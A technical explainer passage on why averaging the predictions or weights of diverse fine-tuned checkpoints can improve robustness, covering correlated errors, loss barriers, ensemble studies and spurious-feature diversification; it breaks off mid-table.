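# Redundant and independent features in fine-tuned checkpoints: why averaging diverse models can improve robustness

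## Checkpoints, features and the arithmetic of averaging

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. Most networks get their weights in two stages. Pretraining fits the network to a large and general collection of data, such as millions of captioned photographs. Fine-tuning continues the training, usually for a much shorter time, on data for one particular task. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during or at the end of a training run. People who fine-tune a model carefully end up with many checkpoints, one for each learning rate or random seed they try, and often several from a single run.

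Practitioners usually keep the checkpoint that scores best on held-out data and delete the rest. They can instead build a composite model, a single predictor that averages the outputs or weights of several checkpoints. Composite models often outperform their best member, especially on data unlike the training data. The gain depends largely on whether the members make errors on the same inputs.

### Features and shifts

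A feature is a property of the input that a model detects and uses in its prediction. A classifier that sorts photographs into airplanes and boats can use wings and hulls as features, but it can also use the background, because most photographed airplanes have sky behind them and most boats have water. Wings are an invariant feature, meaning that their relation to the correct answer stays the same when the data change. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the correct answer in the training photographs but may not elsewhere. A model can score well on the training photographs with either kind of feature.

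A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) separates two kinds. In a diversity shift, new kinds of input appear, such as airplanes on a snowfield when no training photograph contained snow. In a correlation shift, familiar features go with different labels than they did in training, such as when seaplanes float on a lake and boats stand on trailers against the sky.

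The distinction has an exact form. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probability distributions of the training data and the new data, $z$ a value of some feature and $y$ a label. The value is invariant if it occurs in both data sets and $p(y|z) = q(y|z)$ for every label. The values that fail this test either occur in only one data set (call that group $S$) or occur in both with a changed meaning (group $T$). Ye and colleagues measure the two shifts as

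$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y|z)-q(y|z)|\,dz.$$

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose half the training photographs show sky and half show water, and the background matches the expected class 95% of the time. In the new collection, 40% show sky, 40% show water and 20% show snow, and sky and water match the expected class only 60% of the time. The diversity shift is then 0.10, all of it from snow, which is absent from the training photographs. The correlation shift is about 0.31.

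Most of the test collections Ye and colleagues measured have a lot of one kind of shift and little of the other. Most of the training methods they compared beat ordinary training on at most one of the two resulting groups of collections. Shifts can also be hard to see. ImageNet-V2, a second test set for the image collection ImageNet, looks just like the original but contains a fair amount of correlation shift.

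### Two ways to average

Write $\theta_m$ for the weights of checkpoint $m$, $M$ for the number of checkpoints, and $f(x;\theta)$ for the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$. Prediction averaging, also called ensembling, computes

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f(x;\theta_m),$$

and weight averaging computes

$$f\Big(x;\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m\Big).$$

Prediction averaging runs every photograph through all $M$ networks, so it takes about $M$ times as much computation as running one. A weight average is a single network and takes no more computation to run than any of its members. Song and Zheng (2026) give this as its main practical attraction in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. The members can be successive checkpoints of a single run or the end points of several runs. Xu (2023), in *Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and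 Few-Shot Domain Adaptation*, describes separate runs as more effective under distribution shift. The weight average of models fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained model is called a model soup.

If $f$ were linear in its weights, the two formulas would give the same number. Neural networks are not linear in their weights, so averaging the weights may give a meaningless result. Averaging predictions always gives a meaningful one, and the arithmetic is also simplest in that case.

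### What shared errors cost

Let $e_m$ be the error in checkpoint $m$'s score, that is, its score minus the correct one. Suppose the $M$ checkpoints are equally good: every error has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$. The variance of the averaged error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{M^2}\Big[\sum_m \mathrm{Var}(e_m) + \sum_{m\neq k}\mathrm{Cov}(e_m,e_k)\Big] = \frac{M\sigma^2 + M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2}{M^2} = \frac{\sigma^2\,(1+(M-1)\rho)}{M}.$$

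The variance of an average of ten checkpoints combines 10 variance terms and 90 covariance terms, so even a modest correlation between checkpoints removes much of the benefit of averaging. Dividing the variance of a single checkpoint, $\sigma^2$, by the variance of the average gives the effective number of members, $M/(1+(M-1)\rho)$, which is the number of independent checkpoints that would reduce the variance by the same amount.

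| Correlation ρ | Error variance of the average, M = 10 | Effective number of members | Limit as M grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10σ² | 10 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.55σ² | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.91σ² | 1.1 | 1.1 |

For positive $\rho$, the effective number of independent checkpoints, $M/(1+(M-1)\rho)$, approaches $1/\rho$ as $M$ grows and never exceeds it, because the inequality $M/(1+(M-1)\rho) \le 1/\rho$ rearranges to $\rho \le 1$. At $\rho = 0.5$, a thousand checkpoints are worth less than two independent ones. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) apply the same formula to repeated answers from a single language model. They trace it to the statisticians Kish and Cochran, who used it for surveys in which members of the same household tend to answer alike. They calculate that at $\rho = 0.1$ the tenth draw adds about a quarter of an independent one, and the hundredth adds less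 than a hundredth.

The formula also holds when the correlation differs between pairs, provided we use the mean over all pairs. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) treats this mean as a summary measure of redundancy. The mean can be negative, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives its lower limit as $-1/(M-1)$, which is about −0.11 for ten members.

The assumption of equal quality is more serious. If two checkpoints have uncorrelated errors with variances 1 and 4, their plain average has error variance $(1+4)/4 = 1.25$, which is worse than the better checkpoint alone. Adding a weak model for diversity can therefore do more harm than good. Lower variance also does not translate directly into accuracy, because a steadier score changes the predicted label only where the score was close to the decision boundary.

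So far the errors had mean zero. If every member also errs by the same amount $b$ in the same direction, a bias, the expected squared error of the average becomes

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2(1+(M-1)\rho)}{M}.$$

Averaging more checkpoints does not reduce the $b^2$ term. With $b^2 = 0.5\sigma^2$ and uncorrelated errors, one checkpoint has an expected squared error of $1.5\sigma^2$, the average of ten has $0.6\sigma^2$, and the average of ten thousand still has more than $0.5\sigma^2$. For example, if ten airplane classifiers all rely on the background, they all give a seaplane on a lake a high score for "boat", so their average score for "boat" is also high.

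Averaging does not remove such a shared mistake, whether we call it bias or correlation. It is a bias if every run makes it when we repeat the training many times and test on the same photograph. If we instead keep the checkpoints fixed and test them on many photographs, shared mistakes increase $\rho$.

### Different errors, different features, different weights

Researchers call checkpoints "independent" or "diverse" when their errors, their features, or just their weights differ. Only the errors enter the formula. Checkpoints with different errors must compute different functions and therefore have different weights, but neither implication holds in reverse.

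Models that use different features can still fail on the same images. One airplane classifier may look for wings and another for a tail fin, but fog can hide both. In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is in medical imaging. They took 11 public pretrained encoders (networks that turn an image into a set of features), kept their weights fixed, and trained a small output layer on top of each to outline a structure such as a polyp or a heart chamber. On each of five tasks, they counted a case as a failure if its score was in roughly the lowest third of all scores. By the formula above, pools of four different encoders had a mean effective size between 1.56 and 2.92, depending on the task.

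In a larger set of 17 encoders, Choi and colleagues found that the scores of two output layers on the same encoder had a mean correlation of 0.96 to 0.99. The mean correlation was 0.40 to 0.75 for different encoders of one family and 0.19 to 0.65 across families. Different features clearly lower the correlation, but they did not bring its mean down to zero on any of the tasks. These encoders differ more from one another than checkpoints fine-tuned from one pretrained model would, so the correlations between such checkpoints are probably higher.

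Two networks with different weights can compute identical features, even if each has only two hidden units (intermediate quantities computed before the output, also called neurons). Let $a \ge 0$ be the amount of wing in a photograph and $h \ge 0$ the amount of hull. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of $a$ and $h$ and passes on the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The output is a weighted sum of the two units, and a positive score means "airplane". Network A uses its first unit for wings and its second for hulls. Network B is a copy of A with the two units swapped.

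| Network | Weights into unit 1 (wing, hull) | Weights into unit 2 (wing, hull) | Weights from units 1 and 2 to the output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, −1 | a − h |
| B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | −1, 1 | a − h |
| Average of the weights | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0, 0 | 0 |

All six weights differ between A and B, yet the two networks give the same score to every photograph. They are therefore not independent at all, and averaging their predictions changes nothing. If we average their weights instead, each hidden unit responds to a mix of wing and hull and the output weights cancel. Every photograph then scores zero, so the classifier can no longer tell them apart.

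### Why averaged weights should normally fail

The swap works in networks of any size. Let $z$ be a layer's input, $W$ the weights into the layer, $W'$ the weights out of it, and $\varphi$ the function each unit applies to its input. Reordering the units by a permutation matrix $P$ changes the layer's output from $\varphi(Wz)$ to $\varphi(PWz) = P\varphi(Wz)$. Reordering the next layer's weights to match gives $W'P^{\top}P\varphi(Wz) = W'\varphi(Wz)$, which is the original result. Crisostomi (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, identifies this symmetry as a major reason why networks that compute the same function can lie far apart in weight space. A single layer of 100 units has 100! orderings, about 10¹⁵⁸, and nothing steers two training runs from different random starts toward the same one.

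Differences in scale, like differences in order, can make averaging fail. In a network of this type, multiplying the weights into a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the function unchanged. Suppose a unit has weights 1 and 1, and its rescaled copy has weights 10 and 0.1. Their average has weights 5.5 and 0.55, whose product is about 3, while the product in both originals is 1. The error grows with the scaling factor. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) uses this kind of rescaling to prove that the loss on the line between two perfect solutions can be arbitrarily large.

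The standard way to measure the damage is to walk along the straight line from one checkpoint to the other and watch the loss, the quantity that training minimises. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, the height of the loss barrier between $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ is

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\ \mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)\ -\ \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_A)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big).$$

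Two checkpoints are linearly connected if the loss stays low at every point on the line between them, so that the barrier height is close to zero. In the two-unit example, the score at position $\lambda$ is $(1-2\lambda)^2(a-h)$. It falls to a quarter of its full value at $\lambda = 0.25$, reaches zero at the midpoint and returns to its full value at $\lambda = 1$. If each photograph contains one unit of wing or one unit of hull and the loss is squared error, the barrier height is 1, which is the loss of a classifier that always outputs zero.

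### What a shared start changes

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, copied a network and trained each copy to the end with the examples in a different random order. They then measured the error at 30 points on the line between the trained copies' weights, and counted a rise of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier. When they copied the network before training it, the error in the middle rose to the level of random guessing in every network except a small one for handwritten digits. The barrier disappeared when they made the copies later, after 3% of training for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and 20% for ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet dataset.

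Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights share a long stretch of training. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned pairs of ResNet-50 networks from the same ImageNet weights on drawings, photographs and chest X-rays, and found no barrier between the two networks in a pair. Pairs trained on the same data from random weights had clear barriers, even when both networks started from the same random weights.

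The likely explanation follows from the two-unit network. Pretraining has already settled which unit detects wings and which detects hulls. Fine-tuning moves the weights comparatively little, so unit 1 does roughly the same job in both checkpoints, and averaging them blends two versions of a wing detector. The distance between checkpoints also matters in itself. By Song and Zheng's bound for smooth losses, the loss at the midpoint exceeds the mean loss of the two ends by at most $\tfrac{K}{8}\lVert\theta_A-\theta_B\rVert^2$, where $K$ limits how sharply the loss can curve. On the photographs in Neyshabur and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuned pair lay 193 units apart and the pair from random weights 815, so the bound is about 18 times tighter for the fine-tuned pair, given the same $K$. On the chest X-rays, the distances were 200 and 255, so the bound is only about 1.6 times tighter.

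Large language models seem to tolerate a good deal of change to their pretrained weights. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of several models and found that benchmark scores stayed the same up to a certain amount of noise, then collapsed. The safe region was larger in larger models, but it does not extend equally in every direction, since a short step along the worst direction ruined every ability they tested.

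When checkpoints are close enough together, the network's output is nearly linear in its weights between them. Averaging the weights then gives nearly the same predictions as averaging the checkpoints' predictions, and the variance formula also applies to the weight average, with an added term for the distance between checkpoints.

Averaging two independently trained networks normally fails, but it can sometimes work if software first finds a reordering that lines them up. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), Ito, Yamada and colleagues needed no reordering when they made their networks 16 or 32 times wider than usual. On small image datasets, the averaged networks were 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals, but their loss came close to the originals' only after the researchers rescaled the logits (the scores for each class before conversion into probabilities).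 In the other direction, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports text classifiers that were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model but are not linearly connected.

Starting from the same pretrained weights also makes the checkpoints' features more similar, as Neyshabur and colleagues measured in the same experiments. On a scale where 1 means identical features, two networks fine-tuned on chest X-rays from the same pretrained weights scored between 0.41 and 0.82 in the first four of five layers and 0.16 in the last. Two networks trained from random weights scored below 0.01 in the first four layers and 0.04 in the last. The fine-tuned pairs also disagreed less often about which images they got wrong. Pretraining thus makes the weights suitable for averaging but also raises $\rho$, so any independence between the checkpoints must come from differences between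 the fine-tuning runs.

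## Averaging the predictions of ImageNet classifiers

Prediction averaging works with any classifiers that score the same classes, even if their architectures differ or their weights are not linearly connected. Researchers can therefore combine far more varied models than weight averaging allows, which makes prediction averaging a good way to test whether the gain from averaging grows as the models' errors become less alike.

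### Pairs of equally accurate classifiers

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, ran this test on ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 classes. They trained or collected 82 models and averaged each one's predictions with those of a fixed ResNet-50 that had 76.5% accuracy. Each model differed from the ResNet-50 in its random starting weights, training settings, architecture, training objective or training data. For the main comparison, they kept only models with 74% to 78% accuracy, so that a more accurate member could not explain a more accurate average. They also rescaled each model's logits to make its confidence match its accuracy, because the more confident model dominates the average when the two disagree.

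Their measure of independence is error inconsistency, the share of test images that exactly one of the two models classifies correctly. It is 0 for two models that always fail together. For two models with independent errors and 76% accuracy it is 2 × 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.36. If both models have error rate $p$ and their error inconsistency is $D$, the correlation between their errors is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{D}{2p(1-p)}.$$

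The table gives some of the pairs, with correlations calculated from the published accuracies.

| Second model | Difference from the partner | Own accuracy | Error inconsistency | Error correlation | Accuracy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | starting weights | 76.2% | 0.085 | 0.76 | 77.3% |
| ResNet-50, other learning rate and weight decay | training settings | 75.7% | 0.101 | 0.72 | 77.5% |
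| EfficientNet-B0 | architecture | 76.9% | 0.114 | 0.68 | 78.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | architecture | 74.6% | 0.147 | 0.60 | 78.9% |
| SimCLR | objective | 75.6% | 0.128 | 0.65 | 78.4% |
| CLIP-S | objective and data | 75.7% | 0.169 | 0.54 | 80.4% |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | objective and data | 75.5% | 0.230 | 0.37 | 83.4% |

Averaging the partner's predictions with those of a model trained from a second random start raises accuracy by 0.8 percentage points over the partner alone. Averaging them with ALIGN's raises it by 6.9 points, although ALIGN on its own is slightly less accurate than the partner. CLIP and ALIGN learned from captioned images. ALIGN is "zero-shot" here, meaning it classified the photographs without training on ImageNet's labels.

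Changing the training data alone does not seem to make models' errors differ more. A vision transformer pretrained on labelled photographs from a larger ImageNet collection had an error inconsistency of 0.125, about the same as several networks that differed only in architecture. The largest values came from models trained with both a different objective and different data. Training on the same labels also seems to make errors more alike. Fitting an output layer on top of ALIGN to ImageNet's labels raised its accuracy to 84.7% and raised its error correlation with the partner model from 0.37 to 0.48, by the same calculation.

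The gain depends on more than the number of disagreements. If both models are right about an image, their average is right too. Let $c$ be the share of the inconsistent images that the average gets right. Leaving aside the rare images that the average gets right although both members are wrong, its accuracy is

$$\text{mean accuracy of the two members} + D\,(c - \tfrac{1}{2}).$$

An average that resolved disagreements at random would therefore be no more accurate than its members are on average. Based on the published figures, $c$ is about 0.61 for two models from different random starts and 0.82 for the pair with ALIGN, so both factors are larger for the ALIGN pair.

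$c$ rises because of how confident the models are on the images that only one of them gets right. Two ResNet-50s trained from different random starts are about equally confident on these images, but when a ResNet-50 is paired with CLIP-S, the model that is right tends to be more confident. CLIP-S did better on human-made objects and ResNet-50 on nature, which suggests that each had learned features the other lacked. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues checked this by joining the features of two models and fitting a new output layer to them. They needed 2,304 features to reach 76% accuracy when the models came from different random starts, but only 512 when the second model was trained on different data.

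Even a much weaker model can help if it is different enough. Averaging in a zero-shot CLIP model with 63% accuracy raised ResNet-50's accuracy to about 78%. Adding only models below 78% to one with 82.9% accuracy raised accuracy to 86.7%. But averaging ResNet-50 with a model at 90.2% gave 89.0%, less than the stronger model achieved alone.

These accuracies were all measured on ImageNet's own test images, so they don't show whether independent errors also help under distribution shift. The models in each pair at the bottom of the table also differ from each other far more than checkpoints fine-tuned from one pretrained model do. Those checkpoints resemble the pairs in the first two rows, where the gain is about one point.

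### Separate starts and single runs

Networks that differ only in their random seed still make different predictions. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) investigated why in *Deep Ensembles*. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks with the same architecture, each trained from its own random weights. They compared such networks with successive checkpoints of a single run, and with networks sampled from the weight space around one run's solution.

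On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, checkpoints of one run gave largely the same predictions. Sampled networks could be far from the trained network in weight space and still make much the same predictions. Networks trained from separate starts reached similar accuracy but disagreed on many more images. They also differed more on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. Their predicted probabilities diverged from their group's mean by 0.384, compared with 0.153 for checkpoints of one run.

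Corrupting the CIFAR-10 images with effects such as blur widened the gap, which may explain why deep ensembles hold up comparatively well under distribution shift. More recently, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reported that a single network's accuracy fell from 94.1% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images to 55.8% on the most heavily corrupted ones. A deep ensemble did best on both sets. BatchEnsemble, which saves memory by having its members share most of their weights, behaved much like a single network.

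*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, gives five as a common size for a deep ensemble, with diminishing returns beyond that. The variance formula suggests why. At the correlation of 0.76 between two random starts on ImageNet, averaging five networks reduces variance as much as averaging 1.24 independent ones, and adding more networks can never raise that figure above 1.32.

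Fort and colleagues also varied the starting weights and the order of the training examples separately. Each change made the networks' predictions differ, but changing the starting weights had a larger effect. Checkpoints fine-tuned from one pretrained model share their starting weights, so they lack the stronger source of difference.

### Several sufficient features

Fort and colleagues showed that networks trained from different initializations learn different functions, but they did not explain why averaging those functions should improve accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) offer an explanation in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. They assume that most images contain several features, each sufficient to identify the class, and that a network learns only some of them.

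Their example has two classes with two features each. Suppose either wings or a tail fin is enough to identify an airplane, and either a hull or a sail a boat. Of the airplane photographs, 80% show both wings and a tail fin, 10% show only wings and 10% show only a tail fin. Each also contains one boat feature at a tenth of full strength. The boat photographs mirror this.

Training begins from random weights, which happen to favour one feature of each class. For example, the network might quickly learn to detect wings and hulls. It then correctly classifies the 90% of airplane photographs that have both features or only wings. Once it does so by a wide margin, the loss on these photographs is almost zero, so they hardly change the weights.

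Only the airplanes without visible wings remain, and there are too few of them for the network to learn a tail-fin detector. It instead reaches 100% training accuracy by memorising incidental noise in each of these pictures. That noise does not recur in new photographs, so the network fails on the 10% of new airplanes that show only a tail fin.

Another network has an even chance of learning tail fins instead, in which case it fails on the 10% that show only wings. Two networks therefore fail either on the same airplanes or on entirely different ones. In the second case their average classifies all the airplanes correctly, because one detection at full strength outweighs up to nine faint traces of a boat. The probability that all of $M$ networks learn the same airplane feature is $2^{1-M}$, so the expected error on airplanes is

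$$10\% \times 2^{1-M},$$

which is 5% for two networks and about 0.6% for five.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved a general version for a two-layer convolutional network. If a share $\mu$ of the images show only one feature of their class, a single network has a test error of about $\mu/2$, and averaging the predictions of enough networks lowers the error to at most $\mu/100$.

Their experiments fit the account fairly well. On CIFAR-100, ten ResNet-34 networks had a mean accuracy of 71.7%, and averaging their predictions raised it to 76.9%. Training the sum of the ten networks as one large model gave only 68.9%, so the gain did not come from size alone. A single ResNet-34 reached 73.7% when they trained it to reproduce the averaged output probabilities, a method called distillation. One network can evidently hold more of the useful features than it learns from the labels alone.

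In another experiment, each network received only an eighth of the channels from an intermediate layer of a fixed, pretrained network. The accuracy of single networks fell from 76.1% to 70.8%, while that of ten networks' averaged predictions fell only from 80.3% to 78.8%. We would expect this if the information in the missing channels was available elsewhere. On artificial data without several features that are each enough to identify a class, averaging mostly gave little or no gain.

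Allen-Zhu and Li's account is compatible with variance reduction. They present it as an alternative because their networks all had nearly the same overall accuracy, but networks with equal accuracy can still fail on different images, and the variance formula describes those errors. The features that the networks learn determine how strongly their errors correlate.

The proof covers only random starts, which give the smallest gain in the ImageNet table. Extending the idea to different objectives and data seems reasonable, because they change which features are easiest to learn. The idea suggests a smaller benefit for fine-tuned checkpoints, because pretraining has probably already determined many of the features they rely on, such as wings rather than tail fins.

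### A larger network as the alternative

Models that are more accurate on ordinary data are usually more accurate on changed data too, so better accuracy on changed data alone does not show that diversity makes a model robust. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) therefore tested for effective robustness, which is accuracy on changed data beyond what a model's accuracy on ordinary data would predict.

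They plotted the two accuracies against each other for 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models, then added averages of four networks' predictions. The averages fell on the same line as the single models. The coefficients of the separately fitted lines differed by at most 1%. Mixing architectures did not lift the averages above the line either.

The researchers also compared the averaged predictions of four ResNet-18 networks with those of one wider network of similar performance. Both had a Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

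This is strong evidence against a special robustness benefit for ordinary deep ensembles. Still, Abe and colleagues call averaging a reliable way to improve a network on both ordinary and changed data, and add that a single network of equal performance is not always easy to train. Someone who already has several checkpoints can average their predictions without more training. The study used standard networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so it did not test pairs such as ResNet-50 and ALIGN. We don't know whether those pairs would rise above the line, because Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues did not measure it.

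### Forcing strong networks to disagree

*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ensembles improve when their members are trained to disagree, so that they make different errors. Across four training penalties and 574 ensembles, this improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks. It made 61% of the ensembles of large networks worse and did not significantly change another 29%. On ImageNet, the strongest pressure to disagree lowered the accuracy of three averaged ResNet-18 networks from 71.5% to 70.2%. Results on a second CIFAR-10 test set followed the same pattern.

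The loss of a prediction average splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss of the average} = \text{mean loss of the members} - \text{diversity},$$

where diversity is zero if all members make the same prediction. More diversity therefore helps only if it costs the members less than it adds. Large networks are right and confident on most images. If four networks each give the correct class a probability of 0.99, they can disagree more only if at least one of them becomes less confident in the right answer. The penalties could not single out the images that the networks would otherwise get wrong, and most of the disagreement they produced fell on images that an ordinary ensemble already classified correctly. Small networks make more errors and are less confident, so they have more to gain.

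Differences in architecture don't have this drawback, and they slightly improved ensembles whose members were equally good. But the best ensembles, including the best on corrupted images, consisted mostly of the most accurate networks available, even though those networks made very similar predictions.

This objection does not apply to the ImageNet pairs, because nobody forced them to disagree. The models in each pair had nearly equal accuracy, and the large gains came from pairing models with different training objectives and data. Abe and colleagues likewise name additional training data as an exception to their finding. Disagreement alone is therefore a poor target when choosing checkpoints, since two checkpoints can disagree because one of them has become worse.

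### Correlated errors among language models

Large language models make correlated errors, even though they come from many companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if wrong choices were random. Among 349 models on the HuggingFace leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13%.

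Models agreed more when they came from the same company, shared a base architecture, or were more accurate. Two Llama models, one of them a vision model built on a related text model, chose the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both failed. That pair is probably the most similar to two checkpoints fine-tuned from the same model.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a finer measure that they call CAPA. For $N$ questions, with $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ as the probabilities that two models give to option $o$, it is

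$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

Here $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models that are as accurate as the pair being compared and spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 when the pair agrees only this much, and it rises as the pair's mistakes become more alike. Unlike error inconsistency, it distinguishes models that choose the same wrong answer from models that choose different ones. Across 130 models, CAPA rose with accuracy, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers. They did not establish the cause, but question difficulty seemed to explain little of the trend.

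This matters for voting, the usual way to combine answers when there are no comparable scores to average. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a limit for majority votes on two-option questions. Each model errs when a hidden, normally distributed quantity falls below a threshold, and these quantities have correlation $\rho$ between models. If each model has error rate $\varepsilon$, the error of a vote among infinitely many models is

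$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that err 20% of the time, the vote still errs 0.4% of the time at $\rho = 0.1$, 12% at $\rho = 0.5$ and 19% at $\rho = 0.9$.

Three studies from 2026 found that voting can add little in practice. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about images. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and *SLMJury* (2026) used panels of three small language models to judge whether answers were correct.

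| Task | Models voting | Best single model | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images, VQAv2 | 17 | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| Questions about images, GQA | 17 | 64.3% | 64.0% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Judging answers, best panel | 3 | 89.55% | 89.61% |

On the legal questions, at least one model answered correctly 98.4% of the time, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Correlated errors may not explain the whole shortfall, since a plain majority vote also gives weak models as much influence as strong ones.

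Repeated answers from one model also share errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy did not solve this problem in competition mathematics. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that voting can still work despite correlated failures if the wrong answers differ from one another. When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. In the multiple-choice results, however, the wrong votes were concentrated on one option.

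When models are related, the number of voters is a poor measure of how much independent evidence they provide. Bugaud found a mean error correlation of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 between them, and estimated that the 17 models were equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters, depending on the test. Five of the models belonged to one family, including three versions fine-tuned from a 7-billion-parameter model. On 2.5% of the VQAv2 questions, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it.

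One remedy is to choose one answer per family and then take a vote across families. With more weight on the stronger families, this method raised VQAv2 accuracy from 86.7% to 87.2%. It lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, because the largest family was also the best at reading.

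## Digits with 32 colour patches

The correlation between two models' errors shows how often they fail together, but not which features caused the failures. Researchers cannot list every feature a network uses in ordinary photographs, so in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) used a mathematical model and artificial images whose features they had added themselves. They wanted to find out whether averaging can help when every model being averaged relies on spurious features.

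### Two wrong answers with a correct mean

The opening example has three classes: dogs, cows and camels. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, while the background and the fur are spurious. In the training photographs, dogs have black fur and stand on a floor, cows have spotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. One model has learned shape and background, and the other has learned shape and fur. Both classify the training photographs correctly.

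A new photograph shows a brown dog on grass. The two models give it these logits:

| Features used | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Mean of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The mean of the two models is right even though each model is wrong. The shape supports "dog" in both models, so averaging keeps that evidence at full strength. Each misleading feature affects only one model, so averaging halves its strength.

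The example depends on the two models making different mistakes. If the dog had spotted fur, both models would answer "cow", and so would their average. The example also needs at least three classes. With only two, if both models give the wrong class the higher logit, their average does too.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's account, a network fails because the feature it learned is missing from the picture, whereas here the feature is present but indicates the wrong class.

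### Counting the failures

In the mathematical model, each feature that a classifier uses adds 1 to the logit of one of three classes. An invariant feature always adds it to the correct class. A spurious feature does so throughout the training data, but on new data, with probability $p$, it instead adds 1 to a class picked at random. Since the random pick can be the correct class, a spurious feature supports the correct class with probability $1-2p/3$ and each wrong class with probability $p/3$. A little random noise breaks ties.

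Suppose that two models each use two invariant and three spurious features, with no feature in common. Write a model's logits with the correct class first. The model is clearly wrong only if all three spurious features support the same wrong class, which gives (2, 3, 0) or (2, 0, 3). Each of these has probability $p^3/27$. A tie arises if two spurious features support one wrong class and the third supports the other, as in (2, 2, 1). This can happen in six ways, also with probability $p^3/27$ each, and the model loses half of the ties. Its error rate is

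$$\frac{2p^3}{27} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{6p^3}{27} = \frac{5p^3}{27}.$$

The paper's main text mistakenly gives $p^3/9$ instead of the $5p^3/27$ derived in its proof. At $p = 0.9$, the corrected formula gives an accuracy of 86.5%, close to the 86.6% that Lin and colleagues measured in a simulation.

For the average, we can add the two models' logits, because halving them does not change which is highest. The four invariant features give the correct class 4 points, and six spurious features remain. The average can fail in favour of a given wrong class in four ways:

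| Spurious features supporting the correct class, this wrong class, the other | Summed logits | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 6, 0 | 4, 6, 0 | wrong | $(p/3)^6$ |
| 0, 5, 1 | 4, 5, 1 | wrong | $6(p/3)^6$ |
| 1, 5, 0 | 5, 5, 0 | tie | $6(p/3)^5(1-2p/3)$ |
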